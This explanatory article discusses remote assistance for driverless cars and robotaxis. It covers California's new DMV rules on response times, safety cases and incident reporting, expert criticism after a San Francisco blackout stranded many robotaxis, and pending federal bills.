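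Human review also provides accountability, because a named person who approves an action can explain it afterwards and answer for it. This makes sense for a satellite engineer who has a day to study the data, but it is less fair to a remote worker who has a few seconds to judge a video feed while a manager measures their handling time. Regulators can hold the company responsible instead. In California, police can send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

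Public duties can also conflict. A firefighter may want a robotaxi to cross a solid line to clear the way for a fire engine while its passenger is trying to get out. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the text of its new rules, requires driverless test cars to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people inside or outside the car. Engineers can program the common exceptions, but it is hard to write a complete list.

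The same rules assign one such decision to people. If a road closure forces a driverless truck off its route, a remote worker must follow the directions of police or traffic staff. If the diversion may break a height or weight limit, the company must make sure the truck can park legally and someone checks whether it can use the route. The worker can't rely only on an ordinary map app, which may not show which roads are legal for trucks. Human review makes sense here because the truck is parked while the worker decides, and the worker has information that the truck's sensors can't provide.

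### The case for relying on tested automation

Automation's speed matters little when a machine can wait safely, but its consistency is useful in more cases. The same software usually gives the same output for the same inputs, so engineers can reproduce an error, correct it and check the correction. They can't do this with a tired worker who misread a scene but would have read it correctly when rested.

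Consistency also spreads mistakes. A worker who misunderstands how to handle school buses puts only the cars they advise at risk, but the same error in the software puts every car at risk. One wrong assumption in the tests can therefore matter more than many individual human errors. Releasing software in stages and auditing the results can limit the damage but not prevent it entirely.

Human review also has limited capacity. A team can approve one release for 3,000 cars or 30,000 with about the same effort, but ten times as many cars may send ten times as many questions. Companies can hire more workers as their fleets grow, but employing enough for a citywide blackout that happens once in several years would be much more expensive. For surges, they need either software that can manage alone or a way to call in help quickly.

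These arguments favour testing only if the tests are good. If a company removes human review because its workers are slow, without showing that its software can handle the same situations, it removes the delay but may still leave errors in place.

### What critics and companies want

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of operators supervising several aircraft, directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she says remote workers are there for when the automation doesn't respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

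Koopman puts more emphasis on evidence, saying in the same report that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that a company can handle an earthquake. He told Fortune that the cars didn't appear to have had a software failure. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. One manager could have made that decision without any extra remote workers.

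Both want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. This combines their concerns well, because a team's ability to handle 100 cars is little evidence that it could handle 3,000. The permit could require a surge drill at the planned fleet size, with a limit on how long cars may block traffic.

Developers told Senator Markey that their cars can drive safely without remote help. Since the blackout, Waymo has been trying to reduce its cars' confirmation requests, which would move a decision from human review to tested software. That may well be the right change for dark traffic lights, but outsiders can't judge it properly without knowing how often remote workers corrected the cars, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

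Other companies are just as reluctant to reveal how often their workers intervene. Tesla told Senator Markey that doing so would expose trade secrets. Cummings told Wired, in an interview relayed by Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, that companies keep the figures private because they would show how limited the systems are. Either explanation is possible, though a high number of requests wouldn't prove her point on its own.

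### Rules that limit delay

California has set specific time limits, but they apply to emergency services and not to ordinary requests from cars. The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). A company that tests driverless cars must certify that:

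- staff who know the car's situation answer its emergency phone line within 30 seconds
- an emergency official near the car can reach such staff within 30 seconds through its two-way voice link
- the company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which is an official's instruction to keep cars out

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these same limits as duties of autonomous vehicle companies in general.

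The limits address the slow hotline responses during the San Francisco blackout, but they cover only the start of the response. A worker who answers after 20 seconds and then takes half an hour to move the car has met the 30-second limit. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to leave, and the cars may take longer to do so. None of the three limits restricts how long a car may wait for its own remote worker or sets a deadline for the fallback, like the ten-second wait in UN Regulation 157.

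In comments on a draft of the rules, San Francisco's transport authority urged the DMV to set standards for the link between cars and remote staff, such as a maximum acceptable lag in camera feeds (SFCTA, 2024). The DMV instead requires companies to state the average and maximum latency of the link and describe the tests that show their operations are robust despite it. For remote assistance, this is probably better than a single limit in milliseconds, because the link usually accounts for little of the response time. It would be better still if companies also had to report how long workers take to answer, including the slowest few per cent of responses.

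The draft would also have required remote staff to work in California, a requirement the city supported. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, objected that this wouldn't improve safety and that working out of state wouldn't cause latency problems. The adopted section on remote assistants doesn't include this requirement. It requires a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request. Companies must explain how they decide how many workers to have available, but the section sets no minimum.

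Other places have fewer rules on remote staff. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote that companies faced no latency standard for data sent to remote workers and that only Florida required those workers to be in the United States. Texas is introducing licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A response plan without a time limit can still be useful, but it doesn't guarantee a fast answer.

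### Rules that demand test evidence

California's rules on evidence go further than its limits on delay. Companies must submit a safety case covering 14 areas, including remote operations, cybersecurity and incident response. They must explain in it how they test their incident response plans, for example with simulations or dry runs. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that no single safety standard covers all of automated driving, so companies must set out the standards and methods they used. They describe how their evidence supports the safety case but don't have to submit all of it.

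This flexibility leaves a lot to the DMV's judgement. Covington notes that the DMV must be satisfied that a deployed system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The DMV may bring in outside experts to help assess a safety case.

Companies must also test in stages, first with a safety driver and then without one. A light vehicle needs at least 50,000 miles at each stage, or 100,000 in total, before driverless commercial service. Heavy trucks need a million miles. These distances can reveal common faults, but they can't establish that serious crashes are rare. At 95% confidence, 100,000 miles without a serious crash would show only that such crashes happen less often than about once every 33,000 miles.

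Seven kinds of change, such as operating on different days or at a different level of automation, require a modified permit and more testing. The DMV can therefore review important changes before they reach the road, but a company may have to wait for permission to make an improvement.

After deployment, the DMV relies partly on company reports. It no longer requires companies to report every time a test driver switches off the automation, because many of those events were routine and gave little information about safety. Companies now report system failures, hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations", among other things. A stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives advice and drives off by itself would not count. If the 1,500 cars that stalled in San Francisco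 did so today, many of them could be missing from the statistics.

### Proposals in Congress

On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a bill to regulate remote assistance. The bill would set standards for the workers' location and qualifications and for the latency between them and the cars, and would require companies to report on their operations. The announcement doesn't specify a latency limit, and a limit on latency alone would not cover the time a request waits in the queue. Markey also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the companies' practices.

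Two other proposals would deal more directly with stopped cars. The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in the Senate in January 2026, would make companies report their mileage, injuries and unplanned stoppages, according to a separate release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Depending on how regulators define a stoppage, these reports could include the waits that California's definition leaves out. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to set national standards to keep automated vehicles from obstructing emergency services.

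Koopman has suggested a federal test standard for high-risk traffic rules, including those for school buses, red lights and railway crossings. He accepts that passing a road test wouldn't prove a car safe. But the test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road, and would give regulators firmer grounds for a recall if a car passed and later broke the same rules.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 could change the balance between state and federal regulation of automated vehicles. *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Congressman Bob Latta, 2026) presents the bill as a way to strengthen safety requirements and clarify NHTSA's authority. *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (FreightWaves, 2026) reports that an earlier discussion draft would have overridden state restrictions on automated vehicles and required a new kind of federal safety standard.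 A law in that form could displace parts of California's rules, possibly including the 30-second limit, before any federal limit on delay replaced them.
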